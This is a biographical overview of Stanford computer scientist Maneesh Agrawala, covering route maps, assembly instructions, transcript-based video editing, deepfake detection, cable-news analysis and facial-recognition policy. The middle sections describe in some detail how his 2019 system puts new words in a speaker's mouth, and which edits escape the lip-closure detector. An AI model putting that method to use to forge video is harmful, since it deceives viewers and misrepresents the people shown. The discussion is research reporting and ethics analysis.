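# Maneesh Agrawala: career and work in graphics, visual explanation and generative AI interfaces

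## Who is Maneesh Agrawala, and what has his career been?

Maneesh Agrawala is a computer scientist who works on computer graphics, human-computer interaction and visualization. He is the Forest Baskett Professor of Computer Science at Stanford University and directs the Stanford side of the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Stanford runs with Columbia University's journalism school. He also consults for Roblox, which runs an online platform where people build and play 3D games.

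For most of his career, Agrawala has built software that does part of a skilled designer's or editor's job, such as drawing a route map or cutting a video. Much of his recent work uses generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, video, 3D objects or code in response to a prompt, which is usually a written request. He matters to the debate on controllable AI mainly because of two pieces of work from 2023. In March he published the essay *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*, which criticizes prompts as a way of controlling these models. In October he and two members of his group, Lvmin Zhang and Anyi Rao, presented ControlNet, a method for steering an image generator with a sketch or other visual guide as well as with words.

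### What he studies

Computer graphics is the study of how to make and change images, animations and 3D shapes with a computer. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Visualization presents data or ideas as pictures that people can read and reason with. Much of Agrawala's work belongs to all three fields. For example, a route map on a screen is an image that an algorithm has to draw, a display of data about roads, and a tool that a driver has to use at a junction.

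On his homepage, Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford University describes his research as a search for "cognitive design principles", which he then builds into automatic and interactive tools. These principles are rules about what makes a picture or recording easy to understand. Researchers can draw them from how people perceive and think, or from what experts do in practice.

His work on treemaps is a small example. A treemap fills a large rectangle with smaller ones whose areas stand for quantities, such as the sizes of the folders on a disk. In *Perceptual Guidelines for Creating Rectangular Treemaps* (2010), whose abstract is on his Stanford University faculty profile, *Maneesh Agrawala*, he and his co-authors tested designers' common assumption that the small rectangles should be as close to square as possible. People compared the areas of two rectangles less accurately when the rectangles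 were very long and thin, and also when both were squares. The brightness of the rectangles had no detectable effect. The resulting rule, that a treemap should contain some oblongs but avoid extreme ones, is precise enough for a layout program to follow.

EmphasisChecker, a tool from 2023, turns research findings about charts and captions into software. Earlier research had shown that readers tend to remember a feature of the data when a chart and its caption both emphasize it. When the two emphasize different things, readers rely on the chart and can miss what is in the caption. Agrawala and his colleagues surveyed 280 chart-caption pairs from news media, government reports and other real sources, and found that the captions often emphasized something other than what stood out in the chart. EmphasisChecker marks the visually prominent features of a chart and the features its caption refers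 to, then highlights any mismatch. The writer decides what to do about it. People in a user study found the tool useful and easy to use, though this is a weaker result than showing that readers understood more from the revised charts.

### Stanford, Microsoft and Berkeley

Agrawala received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford in 1994. A class in computer graphics led him to the field. "It all fell into place", he told Deng (2009) in *Blair alumnus named MacArthur Fellow*, an interview for his old high school's student newspaper. He stayed at Stanford for a doctorate in computer science. His adviser was Pat Hanrahan, a professor of computer graphics, and he received the degree in 2002, according to Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Maneesh Agrawala* and Stanford University's *People*, the graphics laboratory's list of alumni. He and Hanrahan were still publishing together twenty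 years later, on how programmers read and reason about code.

Agrawala's dissertation, *Visualizing Route Maps* (2002), takes the same approach as his later work. He began with research in psychology and cartography on how people think about routes, then studied how people draw maps by hand, and finally wrote the algorithms for LineDrive, a system that drew simplified driving maps automatically.

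He went from Stanford to Microsoft Research, where he studied HCI and visualization, he told Deng. The sources disagree slightly about when he left. The MacArthur Foundation's *Maneesh Agrawala* (2009) lists him there from 2002 to 2006, but his Stanford University profile has him on the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, from 2005. Deng writes that he spent three years at Microsoft, which fits a move in 2005. The foundation's date may be a mistake, or he may have kept an affiliation with Microsoft for a while after starting at Berkeley.

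He taught electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley for ten years. He received an Okawa Foundation research grant in 2006, then in 2007 a Sloan fellowship and a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to faculty early in their careers. In 2008 he received the Significant New Researcher Award from SIGGRAPH, the main professional body and conference for computer graphics. He also co-taught a short course on computation and journalism at that year's conference. According to the Brown Institute's *Maneesh Agrawala, Next Director of Brown @ Stanford*, it was the first ever on the subject. His interest in this area later took him back to Stanford.

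### The MacArthur Fellowship

In September 2009 the MacArthur Foundation named Agrawala one of that year's 24 MacArthur Fellows. The fellowship, which journalists call the "genius award", came with $500,000 that he could spend as he wished. Candidates cannot apply, and he had not known anyone had nominated him.

In its citation, the MacArthur Foundation credited him with using cognitive psychology to find the principles behind good illustrations and writing algorithms that apply them. It picked out LineDrive and a system that produces step-by-step assembly instructions for things as different as household items and aircraft engines. It also named a program that illustrates complicated 3D objects, such as anatomical models, and lets the user pull parts aside, enlarge them or collapse them again.

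The MacArthur Foundation called Agrawala a "computer vision technologist", and its pages still use that title. It is a poor fit for his work up to 2009. Computer vision uses machines to extract information from images, for instance by recognizing a face in a photograph, whereas in most of Agrawala's work the computer made the picture and a person read it. The foundation's citation places him where visualization, HCI and computer graphics meet, and does not mention vision research. The title has become more accurate since 2021, as he has published regularly at computer vision conferences, and ControlNet won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision.

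His plans for the money predicted his next decade of work fairly well. He told Deng that he would continue working on visual displays but also wanted to study "how people tell stories in radio and print". In 2012 he became a science and creativity adviser to the radio program *Studio 360*. By 2015 he and his students were publishing tools for people who record spoken narration, and a system for editing video of a person talking by editing the transcript followed in 2019. For print, his group worked on linking a document's text to the tables it discusses (2018) and on turning written articles into narrated slideshows (2020). His subject had widened from pictures to recordings and stories, but his method was still largely to find out what experts do and build it into a tool.

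His later honors include an Allen Distinguished Investigator Award in 2014. In 2021 the professional society ACM elected him to its SIGCHI Academy, which honors leading researchers in human-computer interaction, and in 2022 it made him a Fellow.

### The Brown Institute

Agrawala returned to Stanford in the fall of 2015 as a professor of computer science and director of the university's half of the Brown Institute. Helen Gurley Brown, who edited *Cosmopolitan* from 1965 to 1996, had funded the institute in 2012 with a $30 million gift. She gave it in memory of her husband, David Brown, a film producer who had studied at both Stanford and Columbia's journalism school. The institute was meant to bring together people who make stories and people who make the technology for telling them. "Great content needs useable technology", she said in Columbia University's announcement, *J-School and Stanford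 Engineering announce joint gift from David and Helen Gurley Brown*.

Each school received $12 million, and Columbia also received the remaining $6 million. Columbia's plans included a newsroom in the journalism school's building. According to The Stanford Daily's *Media lab to open in fall* (2012), half of each school's $12 million was to support a director and a fellow, and the other half was an endowment for student projects. The institute therefore has two directors: Mark Hansen, a professor of journalism, on the East Coast, and Agrawala on the West Coast.

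Bernd Girod, the Stanford engineering professor who directed the institute before him, called Agrawala's research "an ideal match with the mission of the Institute". Stanford Engineering's *UC-Berkeley Professor Named Next Director of Brown Institute* cited his work on visual communication, interactive tools for digital storytelling and how people analyze data together through pictures, and mentioned the 2008 journalism course. Agrawala's later work supports Girod's description, though such announcements are bound to flatter. In 2020, for example, he and colleagues released the Stanford Cable TV News Analyzer, which lets anyone examine who and what appeared on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC over a decade.

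The institute spends its money mainly through Magic Grants, which it awards each year to teams with ties to either university. According to the Brown Institute's *Now Live*, a grant lasts up to a year and is worth up to $150,000, or $300,000 if the team has members at both universities. It can cover salaries, production, prototypes, software and equipment. Each campus has its own jury, and applicants have to show that they have an original idea that is likely to have an impact, a strong team and a realistic timetable. By early 2026 the institute had funded more than 150 projects and nearly 400 people.

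The funded projects vary widely. One team in the 2026-27 round is testing soil and water near Cold War nuclear weapons sites, and a Stanford-led team in the previous round set out to turn more than 60,000 historical sewing patterns into 3D garments. But several recent Stanford projects address the problem in Agrawala's 2023 essay. Stanford Engineering's *The Brown Institute announces its 2025-2026 Magic Grant recipients* describes a proposal by the doctoral students Jiaju Ma, Yunzhi Zhang and Vishnu Sarukkai to make AI-generated visuals follow instructions more faithfully. They plan to represent the user's request and the resulting image or animation as programs. Software can then check one against the other and correct the result, so the user doesn't have to find the fault and try another prompt.

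A year later Ma won a second grant, with the postdoctoral researcher R. Kenny Jones, for a tool named VibeAnimation. According to the Brown Institute, when an animator asks a language model to "make the star twinkle", the result tends to look like an average of the internet rather than the particular twinkle the animator had in mind. With VibeAnimation, the animator would supply example animations, and the system would turn them into components with adjustable settings. The animator could inspect and correct these components, name them in plain language and reuse them in other projects. Both descriptions are of funded plans, so neither is evidence yet that the approach works.

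Ma and Jones both belong to Agrawala's research group, as do all the recipients of the other three full grants that went to Stanford-only teams in 2026-27. Those three grants fund tools to edit action scenes, to transfer a visual style from one set of 3D objects to another, and to produce pen-and-ink renderings from a written description. The Stanford list is therefore a fairly good guide to where his group is heading. Agrawala said of the whole round that many of the projects "leave humans with the decision-making control" while AI does the routine and tedious parts of the work.

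### Current posts

As of mid-2026, Agrawala's Stanford homepage lists him as a professor at Stanford, director of the Brown Institute and "consulting AI Scientist" at Roblox. In the 2025-26 academic year he taught courses on data visualization, computational journalism and HCI, subjects that cover most of his career so far.

He has been connected with Roblox since at least August 2022, when Roblox (2022) listed him as a visiting professor in its research group. Neither page describes his duties, but his publications give some idea of them. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on a basic operation for combining 3D shapes with Morgan McGuire, then the company's chief scientist, and several others from the same list. At SIGGRAPH in July 2026 he had two papers with Roblox researchers. One of them, *CubePart*, describes a generator of 3D objects that lets the user control the separate parts.

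## How did he turn design principles into automatic maps and instructions?

Agrawala built LineDrive, the subject of his dissertation, with Chris Stolte, a colleague in Stanford's graphics laboratory. At the time, driving-directions websites highlighted the route on an ordinary road map. *Rendering Effective Route Maps* (2001), by Agrawala and Stolte, argued that these maps were hard to use because they did not separate the information a driver needs from what the driver can ignore.

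The main problem was scale. A fairly straight 30 km drive might consist of 200 m on a residential street, 1.8 km on a main road, 27.5 km on a highway and 500 m on a final street. On a 15 cm map with a constant scale, each millimeter stands for 200 m, so the first street is 1 mm long and the last is 2.5 mm. All three turns fall within a centimeter of one end of the map or the other, where the driver can't read them. The highway, where the driver has nothing to decide, takes up almost 14 of the 15 cm.

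People who sketch directions by hand avoid this problem. Psychologists had found that people think of a route as a sequence of turns, and Barbara Tversky and Paul Lee, in *Pictorial and Verbal Tools for Conveying Routes* (1999), found the same underlying structure in route maps and verbal directions. To make a turn, a driver needs to know the current road, the next road, and whether to go left or right. Sketchers keep this information and the rough overall shape of the route, but they lengthen short roads and shorten long ones. They open up tight angles and line roads up with the edges of the page. They also straighten bends, since a driver following a road doesn't need to know its exact shape.

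### How LineDrive draws a route

A separate service finds the route, and LineDrive draws it. The program first simplifies the roads by removing points that define their shape, until most roads are single straight lines. It keeps every point where two roads cross and rejects any change that would create a false crossing or make a left turn look like a right turn. It keeps more of the curves in highway ramps because it helps drivers to know whether a ramp bends sharply, but it leaves out most ramps on long routes.

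LineDrive then chooses a length and direction for each road. It scales the route to fit the image, stretches any road that is too short to a set minimum, and shrinks the whole route to fit again. If the minimum in the example is 12 mm, the three short roads grow from 1, 9 and 2.5 mm to 12 mm each, which makes the route 173.5 mm long. Shrinking it back to 150 mm leaves each of these roads at about 10.4 mm, slightly under the minimum but readable. The 200 m street now looks as long as the 1.8 km road.

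A search improves this first attempt. The program picks a road at random, changes its length by up to 20% or turns it by up to 5 degrees, and scores the result. Lower scores are better. A road of length *l* that is shorter than the minimum *L* adds a penalty of

((*l* − *L*) / *L*)² × *W*

where *W* is a weight that sets how much this fault matters compared with others. In the example, a 1 mm road would add 0.84*W*, but a 10.4 mm road adds only about 0.02*W*. Because the penalty is squared, the program gains most by lengthening the shortest roads. It also adds penalties when a longer road ends up looking shorter than a shorter one, when a road points away from its true direction, and when crossings are false or missing. Another penalty discourages layouts that put the destination in the wrong direction from the starting point.

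The program keeps every change that lowers the score. It also keeps some changes that raise it, with probability e^(−Δ*E*/*T*), where Δ*E* is the increase in the score and *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. This technique, called simulated annealing, stops the program from getting stuck on a mediocre layout that no small change would improve. In the example, the search could end with roads of 12, 20, 103 and 15 mm. All four are readable, and the longer roads look longer again.

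LineDrive places the road names with the same kind of search. A name can run along its road, for example, or sit beside it with an arrow. The program penalizes labels that overlap other things or sit far from the middle of their road. It then adds cross-streets and landmarks where there is room. The last major cross-street before a turn gets the highest priority, because the driver can use it to tell that the turn is close.

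Drivers can't judge distances by eye on a map distorted this way. In the redrawn example, the highway looks about nine times as long as the first street, when it is really almost 140 times as long. LineDrive can therefore print the distance beside a road's name. Agrawala and Stolte also tried drawing the roads in a sketchy pen-and-ink style to hint that the map was not to scale.

A more serious drawback is that LineDrive maps leave out the surrounding area, so a driver who misses a turn or leaves the route to look for parking finds little on the map to help them get back. Agrawala and Stolte partly solved this by also showing an ordinary map of the area around the destination. They intended LineDrive for trips of under 100 miles in a familiar region and thought that a driver crossing the country would still need a road atlas.

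### Did the maps work?

Agrawala and Stolte ran LineDrive on 7,727 routes, all the requests that the directions website MapBlast received in one day. The median route was 52.5 miles long and had 13 turning points. LineDrive took a median of 0.7 seconds to draw a map for a web page and 0.8 seconds for the narrow screen of a handheld organizer. The table shows how many maps had each fault at least once.

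| Fault | Web page | Handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Road under 10 pixels long | 415 (5.4%) | 430 (5.6%) |
| False crossing | 25 (0.3%) | 23 (0.3%) |
| Missing crossing | 15 (0.2%) | 14 (0.2%) |
| Two labels overlap | 37 (0.5%) | 289 (3.7%) |
| Label touches a road | 901 (11.7%) | 2,096 (27.1%) |

Many of these faults were unavoidable. When many roads head in the same direction, for instance, there may not be room to make them all long enough to read. In every map with a false or missing crossing, fixing it would have required making one or more roads extremely short.

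By these measures, LineDrive nearly always drew the map it was designed to draw. Early in the project, 79 of 90 people had preferred hand-made prototypes to maps drawn to scale, according to *Design Principles for Visual Communication* (2011), a later article by Agrawala and his colleagues. In a public trial from October 2000 to March 2001, LineDrive served over 150,000 maps, and 2,242 people filled in a feedback form. Of these, 55.6% said they would use LineDrive maps instead of standard driving directions, 43.5% would use them along with standard directions, and 0.9% would keep using what they already used.

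In his dissertation, Agrawala combined the first two groups and reported that just over 99% of users preferred LineDrive maps to standard maps alone. This is correct, but nearly half of them wanted both, as one would expect if drivers worried about leaving the route. The respondents had chosen to give feedback, and the form covered what they liked, not whether they had missed a turn. Agrawala and Stolte did not report a test comparing how well people drove with each kind of map.

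MapBlast made LineDrive its default style in March 2001, and at its peak the system served more than 750,000 maps a day. This is good evidence that the maps were usable, since people could easily have gone elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they were better, because people tend to accept a default.

### Assembly instructions

Agrawala's next large project was a program that drew instructions for assembling furniture, toys and other everyday objects. The evidence for it was stronger, because he and his colleagues measured how well people did a task. For LineDrive he could rely on existing psychology about routes, but much less was known about what makes assembly instructions clear, so the group, which included Tversky, ran its own experiments. Heiser, Phan and colleagues describe the approach in *Identification and Validation of Cognitive Design Principles* (2004).

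The experiments used a TV stand and had three phases, each with new participants. In the first, people assembled the stand guided only by a photograph of the finished product, then drew instructions for a novice. In the second, people assembled the stand without instructions and rated the ones from the first phase, which the researchers had redrawn so that neatness would not affect the ratings. In the third, people assembled the stand using the rated instructions, to test whether the instructions people preferred actually helped. Those who had highly rated instructions finished sooner and made fewer errors.

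The researchers then found three principles that the best instructions had in common. Each diagram should show one main action, arrows and guidelines should show how the parts fit together, and the reader should be able to see every part added in a step.

In *Designing Effective Step-By-Step Assembly Instructions* (2003), Agrawala, Phan and colleagues built these principles into a program. It starts from a 3D model of an object's parts and works out which parts touch and which block others from moving. It can then find an order in which a person could put the object together.

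*Automated Generation of Interactive 3D Exploded View Diagrams* (2008), by Li, Agrawala and colleagues, uses a similar method. The program starts with the finished object and looks for parts that can move away in at least one direction without hitting anything. Of these, it removes the part that has to move the shortest distance to clear the parts it touches, and records the direction. It repeats this until it can remove nothing more. If it has taken the whole object apart, reversing the order gives a way to assemble it.

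An assembly order can be physically possible and still be hard to explain. If someone puts the top on a cabinet before the shelves, the top may hide the shelves in the next picture. Agrawala and his colleagues therefore designed their program to plan the steps and the drawings together. It looks for a sequence in which each new part can be both attached and seen, then draws each step with arrows and guidelines that show where the parts go.

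In a final test, people assembled the TV stand using the program's instructions, the manufacturer's, or hand-drawn ones. Those using the program's instructions were about 35% faster and made 50% fewer errors. This is the best evidence for any of Agrawala's early systems, although the researchers had used the same TV stand to find the principles. The test also compared complete sets of instructions, so it can't show how much each of the three principles contributed.

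### The general method

*Design Principles for Visual Communication* turns this experience into a method with three stages: identify the principles, build them into software and evaluate the results. To find the principles, researchers study the best hand-made designs, read psychology research and, if that is not enough, run experiments. The article's example of a hand-made design is Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground. Beck straightened the lines and spaced the stations evenly because passengers mainly need to know the order of the stops and where to change trains. But he kept a few bends to give them a sense of where the lines go. Design principles often conflict in this way, so designers have to balance them.

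Software requires that balance to be stated more exactly. The article divides principles into design rules, which a picture must never break, and evaluation criteria, which measure how good it is. In LineDrive, one design rule is that a left turn must never look like a right turn. Road visibility is a criterion, so the program can trade it off against other things. False crossings fall between the two. LineDrive penalizes them heavily but does not forbid them, so a few of the finished maps contained one.

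Agrawala and his colleagues applied the method to other kinds of technical illustration. Their program for exploded views separates the parts of a 3D model to show its interior and how the parts fit together. Another program works out how the gears and other parts of a machine move one another, then draws arrows and a sequence of frames to show the motion. In *Visualization, Understanding and Design*, their introduction to the paper on machines, DeCarlo and Stone called it "a watershed in depiction". Such introductions are usually favorable, and DeCarlo had already written a paper with Agrawala.

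### Does each kind of picture need its own rules?

The method's main limit is that its principles are specific to one kind of picture. For example, a rule about left and right turns doesn't help in drawing a TV stand. *Design Principles for Visual Communication* acknowledges this and calls finding more general principles an "open challenge". It also says that all three ways of identifying principles take a lot of human effort.

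The group reused some of its work for new kinds of maps and instructions. For maps that show all the main ways to reach a single place, such as an airport, it reused LineDrive's distortions and added a rule about how much detail to show near the destination. It also applied its analysis of which parts block one another, first used for assembly instructions, to exploded views. The principles behind a program that produces photo-editing tutorials resembled those for furniture assembly, including step-by-step pictures and arrows that point out each action. There may be general principles for explaining any procedure, but two cases are not enough to establish this.

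Even within one kind of picture, handwritten rules can fail on unexpected cases. Li and colleagues' program can split a container in two to show what is inside. In one example, splitting a long hollow body with parts inside it would have made the picture clearer. But the program left the body whole because the parts could slide out of the end, which meant it did not fit the program's definition of a container. In another, the complicated shape of a spring led the program to move a shaft sideways instead of upwards.

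Li and colleagues showed good results for models with up to about 50 parts, but warned that pictures of more complex models could become cluttered. To reduce clutter, their program lets the user choose which parts to see. *Compact Explosion Diagrams*, a paper by other researchers, argues that this takes more effort as models get more complex and is impossible in a printed textbook. Its solution is to explode one group of parts to represent all the similar groups, which adds another principle from human illustrators.

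Assembly instructions for a TV stand are easy to evaluate by timing someone building it, but a fair test for an anatomical drawing is harder to find. Any labeled drawing will do if the task is to find an organ, and asking which layer lies on top of another may give away the answer. The 2011 article does not solve this problem.

It does suggest reducing the human effort by having software learn the principles from large collections of examples. Agrawala and others had taken a first step in 2007 with a program that learned to label diagrams from a few samples. Skilled designers often find it easier to produce a good example than to explain the rule behind it, so this approach could capture knowledge that interviews would miss. The generative models he worked with later also learn from examples. But a model trained this way may not contain any rule that a person can read and correct, as a programmer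 can with LineDrive's rule about turns.

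## What audio and video tools did he build, and what does he say about misuse?

Editing a recording usually means working on a picture of its sound wave or on individual frames of video. In the Analytics India Magazine interview *Stanford University Professor Maneesh Agrawala On Video Editing Tools, Deep Fakes*, Agrawala complained that most tools make editors work "at a frame level". His group built tools that let people edit the transcript instead.

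*Content-based tools for editing audio stories* (2013), by Steve Rubin, Agrawala and three colleagues, describes an audio editor for people who make radio stories and podcasts. A program matches the transcript to the recording and marks when each speech sound starts and ends. When the producer deletes a sentence from the text, the editor cuts it from the audio, and copying and pasting work the same way. According to the project's web page, UC Berkeley VisLab's *GUI text-based speech and music editor for creating radio/audio stories*, producers can also insert a pause or a breath to split up a sentence, and loop music under the speech.

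Video is harder to cut than audio because the speaker's head may jump at a cut. A 2012 tool by Floraine Berthouzoz, Wilmot Li and Agrawala let editors edit an interview by cutting and pasting text in its transcript, and it hid the jumps with artificial transitions. But it worked well only when the speaker sat still, and it could not add a word the speaker had never said.

### How the 2019 system put new words in a speaker's mouth

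*Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019), by Fried, Tewari, Agrawala and seven others, removed both limits. In one example, the user changes *spider* to *fox* in the transcript, and the woman in the video appears to say *fox*, a word she never said in the original recording.

The system first finds every phoneme in the recording. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the F in *fox*. The system also fits a 3D model of a head to every frame, describing the frame with 257 numbers. Sixty-four of them describe the facial expression, including the mouth, and the rest describe the head's position, the face's shape and coloring, and the lighting. Keeping these numbers separate lets the system combine a mouth movement from one frame with a head position from another.

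It then looks for fragments of video that could make up the new word. Some phonemes sound different but look alike on the lips, and a group of these is a viseme. F and V belong to one viseme, and M, B and P to another. The system can therefore build *fox* from *viper* and *ox*. To compare a phoneme in the video with the one it needs, it calculates a cost:

*C* × (*a* + *b*) + 0.0001 × |*a* − *b*|

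Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two phonemes. *C* is 0 if the phonemes are the same, 0.5 if they differ but share a viseme, and 1 if they belong to different visemes. Long mismatches receive a larger penalty because viewers are more likely to notice them.

Joins between fragments may also be noticeable, so the system adds a penalty of 0.001/*n* for each fragment of *n* phonemes. *Fox* has four phonemes, so a single fragment would add 0.00025, while four separate fragments would add 0.004. The system tries every way of dividing up the new words and keeps the one with the lowest total.

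The system uses only the speaker's expressions from the fragments, because the fragments come from different moments, when the speaker may have been sitting differently. It stretches or squeezes these expressions to fit the timing of the new speech and smooths each join over 67 milliseconds. The head position and background come from real footage around the edit, about one sentence long.

Finally, the system covers the lower face in that footage with one drawn from the 3D model. The result moves correctly but looks crude and lacks the inside of the mouth, so a neural network turns it into a realistic picture. The network trains only on video of that speaker, by learning to turn crude versions of real frames back into the originals. Errors around the mouth count ten times as much as errors elsewhere. Two other networks are used to distinguish its output from real video, which pushes it to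 improve.

The new video is silent, so the user must add a synthetic voice or a new recording of the performer. The system needed about an hour of video for its best results. Training took 42 hours, and finding the fragments for a new phrase took 10 minutes to 2 hours. The system produced visible faults when a hand passed in front of the mouth, and joining happy and sad fragments could make the face look uncanny.

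### Did people believe the edits?

Fried and colleagues showed 138 people a mixture of real and edited clips of two speakers and collected 2,993 ratings. They counted a rating as "real" when the viewer agreed or strongly agreed that the clip looked real. Viewers rated the edited clips as real 59.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% and 82.2% for the two sets of real clips.

The edits were therefore convincing more often than not, but clearly worse than real video. The participants knew the study was about video editing, which probably made them suspicious, since about a fifth of the time they did not accept even real clips as real. Unsuspecting viewers might accept more of the edits. But the researchers normally used a real recording of the performer's voice, and a forger without one would have had to fake the voice as well.

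In the paper's ethics section, Agrawala and his coauthors warned that abuse is especially risky with this kind of video because people sometimes treat it as authoritative evidence of what someone thinks. They wanted synthetic video to be recognizable as such from the context, a statement in the video or a watermark. They also thought editors should get the performer's permission before showing an altered video to a broad audience. They asked researchers to keep developing ways to identify manipulated video, and called for a public conversation leading to "appropriate regulations and laws". They hoped that publishing the technical details would help people working on detection.

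Labels and permission depend on the user being honest, as a filmmaker might be. Forgers, who are the most likely to do harm, would provide neither, which leaves detection and the law as the ways to deal with them.

### Catching the fakes

Agrawala and Ohad Fried, the 2019 paper's first author, then worked on detecting fake videos with Shruti Agarwal and Hany Farid of Berkeley. Their 2020 paper, *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, relies on the fact that people have to close their lips to say M, B or P, but faked mouths often stay slightly open. The researchers tested this on real videos and several kinds of fake, including 83 made with the 2019 system. For each M, B or P, a person looked at six frames around the start of the sound to see whether the lips closed.

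| Videos | M, B and P sounds | Lips closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,582 | 99.7% |
| Fakes made to match new audio | 2,323 | 76.8% |
| 2019 system, short edits | 57 | 70.2% |
| 2019 system, longer edits | 166 | 18.7% |
| Fakes found online | 66 | 90.9% |

Even real videos had occasional mismatches because of transcription or labeling mistakes, so the method flags a video only if it has more mismatches than expected in a real one. With 30 seconds of video and a person checking the lips, it correctly classified 96.0% of real videos and 97.4% of those with short edits. A program that measured brightness down the middle of the mouth did slightly worse, at 93.4% and 92.8%. A neural network trained only on videos of Barack Obama reached 81.0% on the short edits, which showed other people.

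The short edits averaged only 6.5 seconds, well under thirty, and contained two or three of these sounds each, so at the rate in the table a typical clip would have less than one mismatch. *Fox* contains none of the three sounds, so inserting only that word would give the detector little or nothing to find. Lips also closed much more reliably in the fakes found online than in those from the 2019 system. Poor video quality made detection harder too. After the researchers blurred the videos by shrinking and enlarging them, the brightness program could tell an open mouth from a closed one only 83.8% of the time.

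Agarwal and colleagues expected forgers to adapt, and called the contest a "cat-and-mouse game". Both the editor and the detector are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 Agrawala's group released FramePack, an open-source video generator. According to Agrawala's homepage, it can produce thousands of frames on a graphics processor with 6 GB of memory. His publications for 2026 include work on generating long videos and short movies. These generators can create the whole picture instead of altering a mouth in existing footage, so the detector's 2020 scores don't indicate how well it would work on their videos.

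In *Using AI to Detect Seemingly Perfect Deep-Fake Videos* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Agrawala predicted that as manipulation improved, the ability to detect it would "get worse and worse".

### "A human problem"

Agrawala gave his fullest account of misuse in *Using AI tools to tell stories*, a July 2024 interview with Stanford Report, the university's news service. He said that "deepfake" often means audio or video meant to deceive by presenting something that didn't happen. He objected to using the word for everything editing tools produce, since most of the video people watch has been altered in some way. He said everyone should worry about deepfakes, but called them "a human problem more than a technical problem" because the problem is lying.

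Agrawala said that researchers should keep working on detection, though it is "not going to be foolproof", and on red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful output from a system so that they can block it. He also wanted better media literacy and legislation against misinformation and misuse. He said that users will ultimately have to take responsibility for the images they make.

A case from the 2020 US election supports him. Someone doctored an interview with Joe Biden using a cruder technique than Agrawala's, and the interviewer exposed the fake when he noticed that his own question had been changed. Agrawala told Stanford HAI that most disinformation distorts the meaning of things people really said. A perfect detector of altered video would miss a genuine clip with a false caption and would flag a harmless correction to a lecture.

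But toolmakers affect how much effort a lie takes. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (Yao and Fried 2020), a follow-up that Agrawala co-wrote, cut the video needed from about an hour to 2-3 minutes and produced each edit in about 40 seconds. This makes the tool far more useful to an honest editor, who can try several versions of a line, but it also lets a forger target people who have appeared only briefly on video. If the number of lies depends partly on how hard they are to produce, the people who make them easier to produce bear some of the responsibility.

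Agrawala's public statements bear on this objection. He has said that the benefits are large. In Stanford HAI's *How AI is Changing Video Editing* (2021), which introduces a podcast interview with him, he envisioned studios avoiding costly reshoots and people with damaged vocal cords regaining their natural voices. He has also said that his team is always thinking about how people could misuse its tools. The detector shows that the team acted on this concern, and being able to make test videos with the 2019 system helped the researchers build it.

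These answers don't fully meet the objection. Benefits can justify releasing a tool without relieving its makers of responsibility for the harm, and a liar's responsibility doesn't cancel theirs. The hope that publishing the method would help detection is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that detection will keep getting worse. His best reply is that deception was already easy, as the Biden video showed. This is a good reason not to blame synthetic video for most disinformation, but better tools could still add to the problem.

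### Ten years of cable news

Agrawala has also used AI to study the media. *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (Hong, Crichton and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, examined 244,038 hours of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC from January 2010 to July 2019. The researchers' software looked for faces in one frame every three seconds, estimated whether each face appeared male or female, and identified well-known people. It also matched the captions to the audio, so the researchers could measure who was on screen when someone said a particular word.

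The researchers found that men on cable TV news had 2.4 times as much screen time as women in 2010 and 1.9 times as much in 2019. The software judged gender only from appearance and had only two categories, and the researchers acknowledged that this fails to represent transgender and gender-nonconforming people. The study's public website, the Stanford Cable TV News Analyzer, also supports the media literacy Agrawala recommends.

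### Facial recognition and regulation

Hong and colleagues used Amazon's facial recognition service to identify many of the public figures. In the same year, Agrawala took his clearest position on regulating AI in a Stanford HAI policy brief written with Daniel Ho, Emily Black and Fei-Fei Li. *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) backed a moratorium on adopting the technology in government and policing while researchers developed a better way to test it.

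The brief cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a faulty match. *How regulators can get facial recognition technology right*, which the same four authors wrote for Brookings, says that police held him for 30 hours.

Ho, Black and colleagues set out the testing protocol in detail in *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). Companies advertised accuracies above 99%, but they measured them on benchmark photographs that were often clear and well lit. Police might use the same software on blurred body-camera footage. The paper calls this difference in data "domain shift", and calls differences in how people use the results "institutional shift". For example, Amazon advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%, but one sheriff's office said it used no threshold at all. Two departments could therefore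 get very different results from the same software and images.

Under the protocol, companies would publish the images they used to train and test their software, or at least a large random sample. They would also let customers test it on their own images. For instance, an office that wanted to control access to a building would decide what score was good enough, then try the software on pictures from its own door camera. Companies would document every new version, which could prompt a new test. Because people act on the software's results, the authors also recommended experiments comparing decisions made with and without it.

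They limited the protocol to accuracy because people could agree more easily on how to measure it than on whether to use the technology. But passing the test would not make a system acceptable. Ho and colleagues point out that greater accuracy reduces concern about mistaken arrests but increases concern about surveillance.

Agrawala expected much more of toolmakers in the protocol than in his remarks on deepfakes. In the 2024 interview he put the final responsibility on users, but in the protocol he wanted vendors to open their products to inspection and regulators to have stronger powers to audit them. The reason may be that when a deepfake deceives people, someone usually intended it to, while facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest even when everyone involved is honest.

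## Why does he call generative AI a terrible interface, and how do his tools add control?

Agrawala holds users responsible for the images they make with AI, but he also thinks they have far too little control over what they get. *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*, an essay he published on 29 March 2023, is about this lack of control.

Agrawala calls generative AI a terrible interface because people can't form a good conceptual model of it, meaning an idea of how the system works that predicts what each control will do. With such a model, people can easily use even a black box, a system whose users see what goes in and what comes out but not how one becomes the other. Most drivers, for example, couldn't explain what happens between the accelerator and the wheels, but they know that pressing harder makes the car go faster.

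The essay borrows an example from Don Norman, the cognitive scientist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. Norman's refrigerator had one dial for the freezer and another for fresh food, which suggested he could set the two temperatures separately. But a single unit cooled both compartments. One dial set how hard the unit worked, and the other set how much of the cold air went to each compartment.

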